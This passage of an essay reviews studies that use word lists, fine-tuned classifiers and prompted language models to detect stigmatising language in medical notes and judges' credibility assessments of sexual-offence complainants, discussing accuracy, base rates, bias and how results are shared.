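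Chen and colleagues used 5,043 sentences to compare instructing a general language model, with or without examples, with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on many labelled sentences. On the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, the best general model scored 0.858 with instructions alone and 0.901 with 32 examples. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.931 after training on 3,543 sentences. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) also favours fine-tuning.

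But the fine-tuned models' error rates differed more between patients of different races, ages and sexes than those of models given 16 examples or fewer of each kind. Beach and colleagues assumed that their classifier made mistakes equally often about every racial group. They may be right, but their classifier came from the same annotation project as the sentences Chen and colleagues used, so it would be sensible to check a few hundred flagged and unflagged notes from each group.

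Language models have a clear advantage over word lists because they can use context. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, fine-tuned a small model to find stigmatising terms for addiction. They tested it on notes that all contained suspect words, some of which were harmless in context, such as "junky" in "junky cough". The model scored 0.896 and a keyword search scored 0.340.

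The base rate is a problem here too. On a sample from another hospital system in which half the notes were stigmatising, the model scored 0.978. On the full set of 288,130 notes, of which 0.72% were stigmatising, it scored 0.759. That figure averages a nearly perfect score on ordinary notes with a score on stigmatising notes that must have been about 0.52. If the model still found 98% of the stigmatising notes, only about 36% of its flags were correct.

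Sethi and colleagues asked the model to explain 93 flags that the human labels had counted as mistakes. An addiction specialist judged ten of the flags correct, so the model had found wording that people had missed. The model withdrew another 45 when asked to explain them, as it would have if a doctor had challenged them.

How well smaller language models detect stigmatising language depends heavily on how they are set up. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested two such models on 3,643 patients' notes. The most accurate set-up classified 70.2% of the notes correctly. It found 94.1% of the stigmatising notes but also flagged 52.6% of the neutral ones, often because they were long and described serious illness. Without examples, the smaller of the two models flagged almost nothing and found 2% of the stigmatising notes. Both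 models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. Hospitals may still choose small models because they can run them on their own computers without sending patients' notes elsewhere.

Technical improvements will not settle what should count as stigmatising. *From Context to Care*, a commentary on Chen and colleagues' study, argues that the people affected should help build these detectors. Patients might object to a phrase that doctors consider neutral, or not mind one that a guideline forbids.

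Language models now draft medical notes too, using "ambient" tools that listen to an appointment and produce a note for the doctor to edit. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of such drafts with the final versions. They found stigmatising words in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the sections that clinicians had edited. So the software does repeat this language, but the doctors added more of it than they removed. The study used a word list, so some of these words were probably harmless in context. The comparison also can't show whether the doctors would have used more or fewer such words without the software.

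Beach and colleagues recommend programming these tools to avoid words that undermine credibility. This could help patients, since such words can make later doctors less willing to treat them fully and language models less likely to recommend full treatment. But the tools should still record a real discrepancy, such as a blood test that doesn't fit what the patient said, in neutral terms.

### How judges describe complainants

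Unlike doctors, who may leave their doubts unexplained, judges have to give reasons. In *The Perfect Victim*, Habba, Keydar and colleagues (2023) studied whether judges' reasoning reflected "rape myths", such as the belief that false accusations are common or that a real victim reports the crime at once. They examined 855 Israeli verdicts in sexual-offence cases, going back to around 1990.

The researchers first had to find the sentences in which a judge assessed the complainant's testimony. They searched for grammatical patterns, such as any sentence that links "testimony" to a description of it, because a list of words would have missed too many phrasings. Nineteen patterns produced 1,662 sentences, and 67% of the verdicts contained at least one. When people checked a sample, about 73% of the sentences were relevant. Many of the others reported what the prosecution or defence thought.

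Legal experts and law students then sorted a sample of the sentences into eight categories.

| Broad group | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly credible | Not vengeful or making a false allegation | 9.0% |
| Clearly credible | Clear, simple, authentic | 27.1% |
| Credible because | Other evidence supports her | 8.4% |
| Credible because | The accused is less credible | 9.0% |
| Credible but | Her testimony has some problems | 4.8% |
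| Credible but | It stands alone or lacks support | 1.3% |
| Not credible | Several versions, or inconsistent | 9.0% |
| Not credible | Vengeful, inauthentic or making a false allegation | 3.9% |

The shares add up to 72.5% because the annotators marked many of the remaining sentences as irrelevant.

Habba and colleagues draw attention to the first category. A judge who believes a woman because she doesn't seem vengeful appears to start from the suspicion that complainants often are. This reading is perceptive, and it wouldn't apply to any of the words on Beach and colleagues' list, since the sentence is favourable. But the remark may have a more innocent explanation, because a judge has to respond if the defence argues that the complainant wanted revenge. To test which explanation is right, researchers could check whether the defence had raised the point, or compare how judges describe people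 who report other crimes. If judges rarely remarked that robbery victims like Marta weren't vengeful, the suspicion would look specific to sexual offences.

The verdicts are also a selected group. More than 60% of the sexual-offence cases that reach court in Israel end in a plea bargain, so judges write about credibility mainly in contested cases. The verdicts alone also don't show which doubts were justified. Inconsistency is often a reason to disbelieve a witness, but Habba and colleagues note that legal expectations of consistency fit poorly with what victims of sexual violence go through.

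Habba and colleagues fine-tuned a Hebrew language model on part of a set of 200 sentences to classify sentences automatically. It chose the right broad group 76.8% of the time and the right category 63.7% of the time. Individual annotators matched the majority of their colleagues 72.8% and 54.4% of the time, so Habba and colleagues describe the model as on par with people. But only 25 sentences had labels from all five annotators, and the test used only those on which they largely agreed. A single sentence could therefore change the model's score by at least four percentage points, which was its lead over people on the broad groups.

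The model's mistakes resemble those of the medical word lists. When a judge wrote that nothing in certain claims showed the complainant's testimony to be "not credible", the model classified this as a finding that she was not credible, because of the double negative. Replacing "version" with "testimony" in another sentence changed the label. Only 1.3% of the sentences the model classified went into the "credible but" group, compared with 8.5% of the sentences that people had labelled as relevant. The model's totals therefore understate judges' reservations.

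### Choosing the tool, the unit and the audience

Measures of doubt in hospital or court records are much better suited to finding patterns across many authors than to assessing named ones. On average, each clinician in Beach and colleagues' study wrote about nine notes with doubting words in nearly eight years. Suppose half of a doctor's notes are about Black patients, and she writes nine doubting notes. Even if she doubts all patients equally, six or more of those nine would be about Black patients about one time in four. A ranking of doctors based on such figures would mostly reflect chance. A hospital could still investigate a doctor after a complaint, but someone would have to read the notes and hear from the patient.

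Judges have a weaker claim to anonymity because they exercise public power and publish their reasons under their own names. People can fairly criticise what a named judge wrote. Publishing a score for each judge is harder to defend when the software mislabels roughly one written sentence in four and may have only a few verdicts from each judge.

A word list and a classifier do different jobs, so a study can use both. Beach and colleagues used a list to find candidate passages and a classifier to discard the irrelevant ones. People can check a sample of the classifier's decisions, but somebody should also read some notes that contain none of the listed words, since neither step can find doubt that a doctor expressed in other words. A hospital needs a classifier if it wants to compare how doctors treat different groups, but hardly needs one if it only wants to discourage the phrase "poor historian".

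The results could do harm if the wrong people see them. If a flag reading "possible doubt about patient" appears on the chart, the next doctor will notice the doubt more, and the tool will have created another credibility label. Showing the flag privately to the doctor while she is writing is safer, because she can then replace "insists" with what the patient said or add her reason for doubting it. Managers need totals for departments and groups of patients, based on enough notes that chance doesn't dominate them. Outside researchers need a sample of the notes, with the patients' details removed, to check the error rates. The patient needs the note itself and a way to answer it, since she can't learn from a hospital-wide average whether her own doctor believed her.
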